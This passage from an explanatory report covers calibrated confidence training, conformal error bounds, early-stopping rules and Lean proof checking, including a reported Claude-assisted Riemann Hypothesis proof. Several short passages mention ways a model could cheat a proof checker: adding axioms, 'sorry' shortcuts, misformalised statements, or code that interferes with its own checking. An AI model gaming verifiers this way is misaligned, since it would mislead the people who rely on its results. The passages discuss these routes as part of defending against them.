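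When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the Brier reward cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 elsewhere. The gain also depends on the model. On HotpotQA, the error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

Rewarding abstention at a single threshold worked less well. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of half a point for abstaining. When they asked it for probabilities after training, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31.

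A low calibration error on one dataset can also be a coincidence. The model trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it was right about 90% of the time. Outside HotpotQA, even the model trained with the Brier reward often assigned probabilities totaling more than 1 to mutually exclusive answers.

The stated probabilities were still useful for choosing answers. Weighting each vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy, averaged over the seven datasets, than a plain majority vote. In the tests described earlier, Althoubi found no significant gain from such weighting, but his models were not trained this way.

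### Whether longer reasoning improves confidence

Studies disagree on whether reasoning at length makes a model's confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models, each of which had to give an answer and a confidence level. Some reasoning models, including R1-Distill, rarely assessed their confidence on their own, so the researchers forced them to. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also gave the non-reasoning models a two-step procedure and several more elaborate prompts. The reasoning models were better calibrated in every set-up.

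According to Damani and colleagues, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so with deeper reasoning, although asking them to reflect on their own reasoning can help. Damani and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a benchmark on which training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that chain-of-thought reasoning harms calibration measured by sampling. A plausible reason is that a model cannot predict which answers it will reach before it writes a long chain of thought, so it has no simple way to adjust its next-token probabilities to make the frequency of each final answer match the probability that the answer is correct.

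Part of the disagreement may come from measuring confidence in different ways. If six of eight samples give the same wrong answer, confidence measured by sampling is 75%, but the model could still write "40%" after each one. The effect Althoubi found, that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, would therefore affect sampling frequencies but not necessarily stated probabilities.

In experiments by Damani and colleagues on one small model, the training reward affected calibration far more than the amount of reasoning did. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty increased its average output on HotpotQA from 92 to 224 tokens but lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward had a calibration error of 0.09 with 113 tokens when it skipped the analysis.

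The uncertainty analysis did contain some useful information. Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether answers were right. Those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better when the text included the analysis, but one with seven billion did about equally well without it.

### From the best reward to a trained model

The theorem of Damani and colleagues, like the expressivity theorems for chain of thought, does not show that training finds the right weights. A stronger theorem would need to bound the reward a model loses by misstating its confidence, which, by the formula p² − (q − p)², is exactly the average of (q − p)². Damani and colleagues do not prove such a bound, but if someone proved that training always brings this loss below 0.01, the root-mean-square error in stated confidence would be at most 0.1.

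Such a bound would still cover only questions like those used in training. Forecasters can stay calibrated against an adversary by learning each outcome and adjusting their later forecasts, but a reasoning model with fixed weights does not adjust after its mistakes.

Measurement can partly fill the gap for a particular model. Anyone with a set of new questions and their known answers can check whether gradually adjusting the model's stated probabilities would lower its Brier penalty. If the best such adjustment lowers it by only 0.0001, then by the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues, the smooth calibration error on those questions is at most 0.01, however the model was trained. A limit for future questions from the same source must also allow for sampling error.

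## Error rates guaranteed from held-out questions

Conformal prediction makes this allowance for sampling error exactly. It uses held-out questions with known answers to set how cautious a system must be to err on at most a chosen share of new questions. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as requiring no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data.

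### The rank argument

Suppose a model estimates the lengths of rivers. A developer takes n held-out rivers of known length and gives each one a score, which here is the distance between the model's estimate and the truth. She sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as her threshold, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and α is the error rate she will tolerate. For a new river, she reports every length within that threshold of the model's estimate. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 40 km and the model estimates 700 km, she reports a range of 660 to 740 km.

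The proof requires only that the 99 held-out questions and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. If no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The range contains the true length exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. In general,

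$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\Pr[\text{the range contains the truth}]=\frac{k}{n+1}\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac1{n+1}.$$

Ties can only raise this probability, which statisticians call coverage.

The model affects the argument only through the scores. If it output random lengths, the scores would be large and the ranges too wide to be useful, but the ranges would contain the true length just as often. The developer must fix the model and the scoring rule before she uses the held-out questions. If she had trained the model on those questions, their scores would tend to be smaller than the new question's score, and the new score would no longer be equally likely to take each rank.

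The 90% is an average over possible sets of held-out questions as well as over new questions. A particular set of 99 may happen to be easy, which makes the threshold too low. If the questions are independent and there are no ties, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

### Removing doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that makes a text less specific until it is probably correct, since a paragraph has no obvious equivalent of a range of numbers. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and each claim's confidence is the number of these answers that contain it. The system deletes claims whose confidence is below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new text.

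For example, suppose an answer states that Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president, which appears in all five other answers, and that he was born in Idaho, which appears in one. A threshold of 2 deletes the false birthplace and keeps the true claim. This answer's score is therefore 2, the lowest whole-number threshold at which every surviving claim is true. Once people have checked the claims in n held-out answers, the rank rule gives a threshold for new questions. By the same proof as for the rivers, the surviving claims in a new answer are all true with probability at least 1 − α.

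An answer with no claims left counts as correct. If α is 0.1 and half of the answers are empty, up to 20% of the others could contain an error. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests on biographies with α = 0.2, most answers lost about half of their claims, so the system did not simply delete the difficult answers.

They tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, roughly a quarter of the biographies contained no false claim, compared with about three quarters of the answers to search queries and mathematics problems. When they repeatedly split each dataset in half, the average share of correct answers closely matched the target. But the standard deviation between splits was about 9 percentage points, partly because each half contained only 25 questions.

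### Keeping steps only with their premises

Deleting claims one by one can ruin an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model finds two expressions for the slope of a line and sets them equal. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted the second expression but kept the equation that depends on it.

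Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require each step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which. For each threshold, the filter deletes the steps that seem too risky, then every step that depends on a deleted one. People judge which of the resulting texts are sound, and the rank rule picks the threshold. If people judge the texts directly, the lower bound of 1 − α holds even when the graphs are poor, though the filter may then delete more than it needs to.

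The table shows approximately how much text each filter removes. The last two rows use the stricter definition of correctness.

| Text | Filter | Answers without errors after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mohri and Hashimoto | 80% | 50% |
| Search queries | Mohri and Hashimoto | 90% | 25% |
| Mathematics | Mohri and Hashimoto | 90% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Rubin-Toles and colleagues | 85% | 10% |
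| Mathematics | Rubin-Toles and colleagues | 90% | 20% |

A text without errors may still not answer the question. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free mathematics texts included a correct final answer. GPT can also start a second attempt from the filtered text. Its error rate was 28% when it answered from scratch, compared with 26% when it completed texts filtered at α = 0.05 with the older filter and 10% when the filter used the dependency graph at the same α.

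*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, which keeps only the steps in a chain of thought before the first one whose risk score exceeds a threshold. In one example, James has 90 cards, including 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 non-water cards, and the question asks what percentage of his cards are now water cards. The model correctly finds that he has 32 water cards left, but then calculates the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the 8 he lost. That step has a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the rule keeps only the steps before it. A second attempt continuing from those steps gets the right answer, 33%.

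The rule guarantees that the part of a reasoning chain it keeps contains a labelled error with probability at most α. With α = 0.05, it kept about 97% of the steps in arithmetic problems and 82% in GSM8K. Accepting or rejecting whole chains at the same α kept 96% and 78%.

### Rules for when to stop thinking

A risk bound can also apply to a chain of thought that the system cuts short to save tokens. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) describe a word problem about two people's ages, on which Qwen3-32B wrote 1,060 tokens. When they interrupted the model at intervals and asked for an answer, it gave 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and the right answer, 109, from 512 onwards. A rule that stopped at 256 tokens would return a wrong answer to this question, where full reasoning would have been right.

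To limit the share of lost questions, Dong and colleagues use a procedure called Learn-then-Test. Suppose a stopping rule loses k of n held-out questions. If its true rate of loss were α, the chance of seeing so few losses would be

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le k],$$

where Bin(n, α) is the number of losses in n independent trials. The rule passes if this chance is at most δ. The procedure tests rules from the most cautious to the least and stops at the first failure. It can therefore approve an unsafe rule only if the first unsafe rule in the sequence passes, which has probability at most δ.

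With 99 held-out questions and α = δ = 0.05, a rule may lose at most one of them, whereas the threshold rule of Cheung and colleagues would allow four errors. The stricter test gives a stronger guarantee, that with 95% confidence the rule it selects loses at most 5% of questions. The rank argument bounds the error rate only on average over possible held-out sets. With fewer than 59 held-out questions, even a rule that lost none would fail the stricter test.

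Dong and colleagues compared two kinds of stopping rule on 15 combinations of model and benchmark. One stops the model after the same number of tokens on every question. The other stops it when its provisional answers look safe to a small trained classifier. The table shows four of the results at α = 0.05.

| Benchmark and model | Tokens saved by fixed limit | Tokens saved by classifier | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with classifier |
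|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |

The classifier saved an average of 22.7% of tokens across all 15 combinations and the fixed limit saved 20.5%, so most of the benefit doesn't require a trained rule. Accuracy can fall by less than the share of lost questions, because stopping early sometimes preserves a right answer that the model would have later abandoned.

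In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had earlier applied Learn-then-Test to classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Their main classifiers predict whether further reasoning would change the answer, so developers can calibrate them without knowing the correct answers. These classifiers saved up to 60% of thinking tokens without loss of accuracy on questions from the same source as the calibration data, and up to 20% on other benchmarks. A classifier trained to predict correctness was overconfident because the test set included problems the model could not solve.

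A model may also waste tokens on a problem it will never solve. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) therefore added a second threshold that stops the chain if confidence is not rising fast enough. They calibrated on only 50 questions at a time and repeated this 40 times. Without a correction for sampling error, the realised risk on new questions often exceeded the target, but with the correction it consistently stayed below. The theorem assumes that risk changes in one direction as each threshold moves, and their two-step method for setting both thresholds is not fully rigorous.

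A better confidence signal makes these systems more useful without affecting the bound. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained in three different ways all met their risk targets, but the one with the most finely graded confidence used fewer tokens at similar accuracy. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) calibrates the whole procedure at once, which lets it cover stopping rules that keep updating their weights while the model reasons.

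Several of these bounds compare a system with the full reasoning model rather than with the correct answers. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) sends easy questions to a model that saves computation by answering without a chain of thought, and bounds the resulting loss relative to the reasoning model. Its successor, *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026), points out that the reasoning model's own errors add to this loss. If the reasoning model is wrong on 20% of questions and switching models may add 5 percentage points, the guarantee allows an error rate of up to 25%.

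### An average over questions

All the bounds so far are marginal, meaning that they average over questions. A user with one question x would prefer conditional coverage:

$$\Pr[\text{the answer is correct}\mid X=x]\;\ge\;1-\alpha\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), researchers have proved that this is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions. The held-out set will almost never contain x or anything very close to it, so the correct answers near x could be quite different without changing the held-out data. A method that had to be safe in all such cases could hardly ever give an informative result. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the related point that the bound in *PAC Reasoning* does not limit the loss within particular groups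 of questions.

The rank argument also works within each group of questions, so guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. A developer could calibrate separately on algebra and geometry, so that a low error rate in one could not offset a high error rate in the other. But 20 groups with 99 questions each would require 1,980 labelled answers, and each guarantee would still apply only to the average within its group.

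### Different questions and unreliable labels

If new questions are harder than the held-out ones, the rank argument fails. In the extreme case, the new score is always the largest of the 100, and coverage drops from 90% to zero. A new version of the model can cause the same problem even if the questions don't change.

Dong and colleagues tested this by calibrating stopping rules on one benchmark and using them on another. In 18 of 44 pairs, the rules lost more than the permitted 5% of questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) likewise found that claim filters are not robust when the calibration claims come from a different distribution. But Wang and colleagues' corrected thresholds kept risk below the target when moved between competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond. Their method performed poorly when the calibration chains were shorter than the test chains,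 especially with the threshold for giving up. Changing the questions therefore breaks the bound in some cases but not in others.

The guarantee also depends on who labelled the held-out answers. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their own data because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. Rubin-Toles and colleagues note that their outputs are correct only by the annotator's notion of truth, and what counts as a valid step may differ between a schoolchild and a mathematician. Suppose a filter has α = 0.1, but annotators would overlook an error in 5% of the filtered answers. The true error rate could then be as high as 15%. More held-out questions would not help if the annotators kept making the same mistakes.

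### Adjusting the threshold over time

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, respond to changing questions by adjusting the threshold after each outcome. Let $a_t$ be the error level that a claim filter uses to choose its threshold for question t, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the filtered answer contains a false claim and 0 otherwise. The update is

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t),$$

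where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each error lowers the level by 0.045, which makes the filter stricter, and each correct answer raises it by 0.005. If the level reaches zero or below, the filter returns an empty text, which contains no error, so the level rises again. It therefore never falls below −γ. Adding up the updates over T questions gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{a_1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

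With a starting value of $a_1=0.1$, at most 10.3% of the first 1,000 answers can contain an error. As with calibrated forecasting, the bound holds even if an adversary picks the questions.

But this guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual guarantee. A system could meet it by returning nothing for 90 questions and nonsense for the next 10. Errors can also cluster just after the questions change, before the level has had time to fall.

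Like exponential weights, the method needs each outcome before its next update, and checking the answer to a difficult mathematics problem may take as much work as solving it. Dong and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less work but gives less protection. The operator periodically checks a labelled sample of questions and recalibrates if the losses exceed the target. In their experiments, recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the losses back below 5% in every pair.

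## Answers that come with a checkable proof

A formal proof can show that a single answer is correct, even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. If a system returns only answers whose proofs a sound checker has accepted, every answer it returns is correct, however unusual the question. Statistical guarantees instead limit how often a system errs over many questions, and they require people to first label a set of answers as right or wrong. But to use a formal proof, someone has to state the claim formally, which is often hard or impossible outside mathematics and software.

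### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems.

A proof in Lean is an object with a type, and the type is the statement that the object proves. For example, a proof of "p and q" is a pair with a proof of p on the left and a proof of q on the right. To prove "q and p" from it, an author swaps the two halves. Lean computes the type of the new pair and accepts the proof because the type is "q and p". If the author forgot to swap the halves, the type would still be "p and q", and Lean would reject the proof.

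A short proof can cover infinitely many cases. Suppose addition has two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1, and an author wants to prove that 0 + n = n for every whole number n. The case n = 0 follows from the first rule. The author then uses the second rule to write a function that turns any proof of 0 + n = n into a proof of 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1. Lean checks the function once, and the result holds for every n.

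Few people could write long proofs at this level of detail, so a large program called the elaborator fills in what the author leaves out and runs automated searches for missing steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor who can check whether a company's accounts balance without knowing its business.

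The kernel rejects a faulty proof whether it comes from a bug in the elaborator or from a language model that makes mistakes or tries to cheat. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this as moving trust from the producer to the checker. The kernel also uses no random checks, so it has no soundness error to accumulate. If its rules are sound and its code follows them, it never accepts a false statement.

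Before language models could write formal proofs, the main obstacle to producing them was human labour. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees studied it for four years and were still only "99% sure". Hales began a computer-checked version in January 2003 and finished in August 2014. A later project worked on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that software engineers volunteered a few hours at weekends to prove one small goal at a time.

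### What the kernel does not cover

Someone writing a proof in Lean can add axioms. Mathlib rests on three standard ones, and anyone who added the Riemann Hypothesis as a fourth could prove it in one line. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so this kind of cheating is easy to detect.

Authors can also skip steps. If they write "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean issues a warning but lets them build on the unproved statement. Another shortcut, native_decide, runs a compiled program and accepts its result, so a reader must trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Both shortcuts appear in the list of axioms.

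The kernel itself may have bugs, and Xataka notes that Lean's has sometimes been wrong. One defence is to check each proof with several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. As with voting among language models, this works only if the errors differ, and programmers who follow the same description of Lean's rules could misunderstand it in the same way.

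A stronger defence is a formal proof that a checker cannot accept an incorrect proof. However, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker for that logic never accepts a contradiction must therefore assume something beyond the logic itself.

The hardest thing to check automatically is whether the formal statement means what its author claims. The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone formalises it as the claim that for every n there are primes p and q, both greater than n, that differ by at most 2. This version is easy to prove because it allows p and q to be the same prime. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture would still be open. Only a person who reads the statement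 can notice that it doesn't require p and q to be different.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

The zeta function is the sum $1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\cdots$ when the real part of the complex number $s$ is above 1, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part one half, which would mean that the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be. Computers have confirmed this for more than ten trillion zeros, but those checks don't prove it for the rest.

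On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an internal version of its model Claude. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no ordinary written proof. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* reports that the note lists 20 steps between 6 October and 16 November. Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which proves an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admitted that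 he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

A reader therefore cannot rely on the author's understanding. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement certifying that the formal statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement. The four points that the communities checked, listed in menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, match four questions to ask of any proof "verified in Lean" that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published on 12 November.

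| Question | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | The proof uses Mathlib's existing definition, which fits on one line and which Alpöge did not write. |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 files compile. Dozens of people rebuilt the project and got the same 61.6-gigabyte file. |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two comparison tools found a match, and the proof uses only the three standard axioms. |
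| Does it exploit a fault in Lean? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. |

The definition predates the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built up the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib and stated the hypothesis there. In ordinary notation it reads

$$\forall s\in\mathbb C:\quad \zeta(s)=0,\;\; s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\;\; s\neq 1\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

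The condition s ≠ 1 is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ an artificial value at 1.

The line would still be wrong if Mathlib's ζ were some other function. Mathlib contains proofs that its ζ equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, by a standard theorem of complex analysis, so a sceptic can confirm the definition without following how Mathlib constructs the function.

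A theorem with the right name may not prove the intended claim, because its author may have redefined a term in the statement. Comparator, a tool from the Lean organisation, checks the submitted theorem against a separate trusted file that contains the statement without a proof. The statement and every definition it depends on must match, and the proof can use only approved axioms. The organisation uses Comparator to check submissions to its public leaderboard for formal proofs.

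Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so a malicious file might interfere with its own checking. To prevent this, the checkers worked from an export that lists definitions and proofs but contains nothing to run. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) names Lean's official kernel, con-leche and con-ron among the checkers. The last two come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

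Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the checks. He rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got a byte-for-byte identical file. Head Topics reports that con-leche accepted the whole proof in about 3 minutes and another checker, nanoda, in about 28. A third, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. On 22 November two further checks with the official kernel were still running, but ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* notes that the kernel had already accepted every file separately.

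The certified theorem could be false only if several checkers all accepted the same invalid proof, if mathematicians missed an error in a one-line definition and the theorems that support it, or if the standard axioms were unsound. Sutherland put the chance that something was amiss at "approximately zero".

The code also proves a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. It does not cover the wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians expect the same pattern.

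This guarantee covers only the output. It would be just as strong if Claude had first produced a thousand failed proofs, and it gives no estimate of how often Claude would succeed on another open problem. Claude also did not work alone, since Alpöge chose the direction of the research.

### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians have accepted the result faster than they have understood it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

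Some of the disagreement is about what counts as mathematics. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes a column by the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Her objection doesn't depend on doubting the theorem. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, partly because the ideas in one proof often help with the next, and the kernel's acceptance of a proof provides neither an explanation nor new ideas.

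The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, had not decided by December whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had yet published a complete account that people could read.

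In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many had Lean proofs, but others did not, and OpenAI warned that the unformalised results could contain errors. A reader can accept a formalised result after checking its statement and axioms and confirming that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. For the others, somebody has to read the argument. If a referee needed a week for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take one person about 14 years.

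A Lean file also leaves some things for people to check. In September OpenAI announced a solution to another Clay Institute problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean. But according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, people had not yet verified that solution with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. OpenAI's result concerns a fluid subject to an outside force, so a reader has to check which forces the formal statement allows and whether the prize problem allows them too.

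### Training a model to prove its answers

A model could also learn to attach a proof to every routine answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues develop this idea in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. They call a model β-self-proving, relative to a verifier V and a distribution of questions μ, if

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl[\,V\text{ accepts the model's answer to }x\text{ and its proof}\,\bigr]\;\ge\;\beta .$$

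Only β depends on μ; the verifier's soundness holds for every question. If users start asking different questions, the model may prove fewer of its answers correct, but wrong answers remain just as unlikely to pass the verifier.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers a and b. The model gives an answer y and two further whole numbers, u and v. The verifier checks that y divides both a and b, and that

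$$ua+vb=y .$$

For a = 240 and b = 46, the model could answer 2 with u = −9 and v = 47, since −2,160 + 2,162 = 2.

No wrong answer can pass this test, so the verifier's soundness error is zero. Any number that divides both a and b also divides ua + vb, which equals y. So no common divisor is larger than y, and since y is itself a common divisor, it is the greatest one. A model that answered 1 for 240 and 46 could not find suitable u and v, because every sum of multiples of 240 and 46 is even.

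Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000. Without training in proofs, it got nearly every answer right but produced no proof for the verifier to check. They then tried several ways of training it to produce u and v.

| Training | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|
| Examples of accepted proofs | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts | 78.3% |
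| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 96% |

The models still gave the right divisor almost every time. So with the first kind of training, a system that returned only proved answers would have withheld more than a third of its answers even though they were correct. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's method, which finds u and v through a series of divisions. These steps helped for much the same reason that running totals help a transformer compute parity.

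With reinforcement learning from a verifier, people don't need to write the proofs. The model tries many proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. But if the model never produces an acceptable proof, there is nothing to reinforce, so Amit and colleagues started from a model that could already prove some answers.

In principle, the method extends far beyond arithmetic. The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that every yes-or-no problem solvable with polynomial memory has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier, but the prover may need enormous computing power. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve only problems that are solvable in polynomial time, so it probably could not act as the prover for the hardest problems in PSPACE.

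### Turning ordinary reasoning into proofs

Most chains of thought are in ordinary language, so they must be translated before a checker can examine them. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) proposes converting each step into a typed inference, much like the typed proofs in Lean. If the whole chain converts, the result serves as a certificate for the reasoning. The certificate doesn't show whether the written chain is what led the model to its answer.

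Units of measurement are a simple kind of type. A program that tracks units would reject a step that added 3 hours to 40 dollars. But it would not catch the mistake in the earlier problem about James, who starts with 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The model calculated his new total as 90 + 14 = 104. The sum is correct and both numbers are counts of cards, so the step passes checks of arithmetic and units. A checker can reject the step only if it also has a formal version of the problem, in which the new total is 90 − 8 + 14.

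*Don't Trust: Verify* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) therefore translates both the question and the model's solution into Isabelle, another proof assistant. The system discards solutions that fail the check and votes among the rest. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, this beat ordinary majority voting by more than 12%. A language model still writes the translations, so an accepted solution may be a correct proof of the wrong statement.

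Such methods have been seriously limited in the share of questions they can cover. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues found that a language model perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems into Isabelle. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), by Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, a language model turned informal proofs into formal outlines, and an automated prover tried to fill the gaps. This raised the share of competition problems the prover could solve from 20.9% to 39.3%.

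Those models are now very old, and a system that can help produce 17 million lines of valid Lean would presumably do much better on competition problems. But even with better provers, translations still need checking. Suppose a system finds accepted proofs for 400 of 1,000 questions, and 5% of those proofs are for mistranslated questions. Up to 20 of the 400 answers could then be wrong, and the other 600 have no proof. A developer could estimate the 5% from a labelled sample, but that would again give a statistical guarantee, as conformal prediction does.

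For the Riemann Hypothesis, a large community could examine one formal statement that had been in the library for some time. A system that answers a new question every second needs a new formal statement for each one, and nobody will read most of them. One compromise is to show the user a plain-language translation of the formal statement next to the answer. The user would then have to judge a sentence or two instead of the whole argument, although the translation would need checking too.

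### Specifications outside mathematics

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can extend beyond mathematics. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose proving that AI systems will behave safely. Their framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People can check this proof without trusting whoever produced it.

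For a program that controls an insulin pump, the specification might be that the patient's blood sugar stays above a dangerously low level for a whole day with probability at least 99.9999%. The world model would need equations for how insulin, food and exercise change blood sugar, and a range of values for the patients they apply to. A proof could then cover every patient in that range. But if the equations left out the effect of an infection, the proof would still be valid and a sick patient could be in danger.

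Dickson (2024) makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs establish facts about symbols, not about the physical world, and that the most worrying AI threats involve systems too complex to model precisely. Even with good equations, someone would have to measure the starting conditions. Proving that a newly designed molecule will not harm people, for example, would require a detailed model of the human body.

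Supporters of the framework can reply that a world model does not have to be exact. It can allow for a range of values, such as any rate of insulin absorption between two limits, and the proof then holds for every rate in that range. A wider range is more likely to include the true rate, but it makes the proof harder to find because the program must meet the specification for more rates. If the range is too wide, no useful program will meet the specification.

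CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that tests with random programs found errors in every C compiler tried, but that those in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover. The proof could prevent the kind of error it covered because a programming language can be defined exactly, whereas no one has a comparable definition of "harm".

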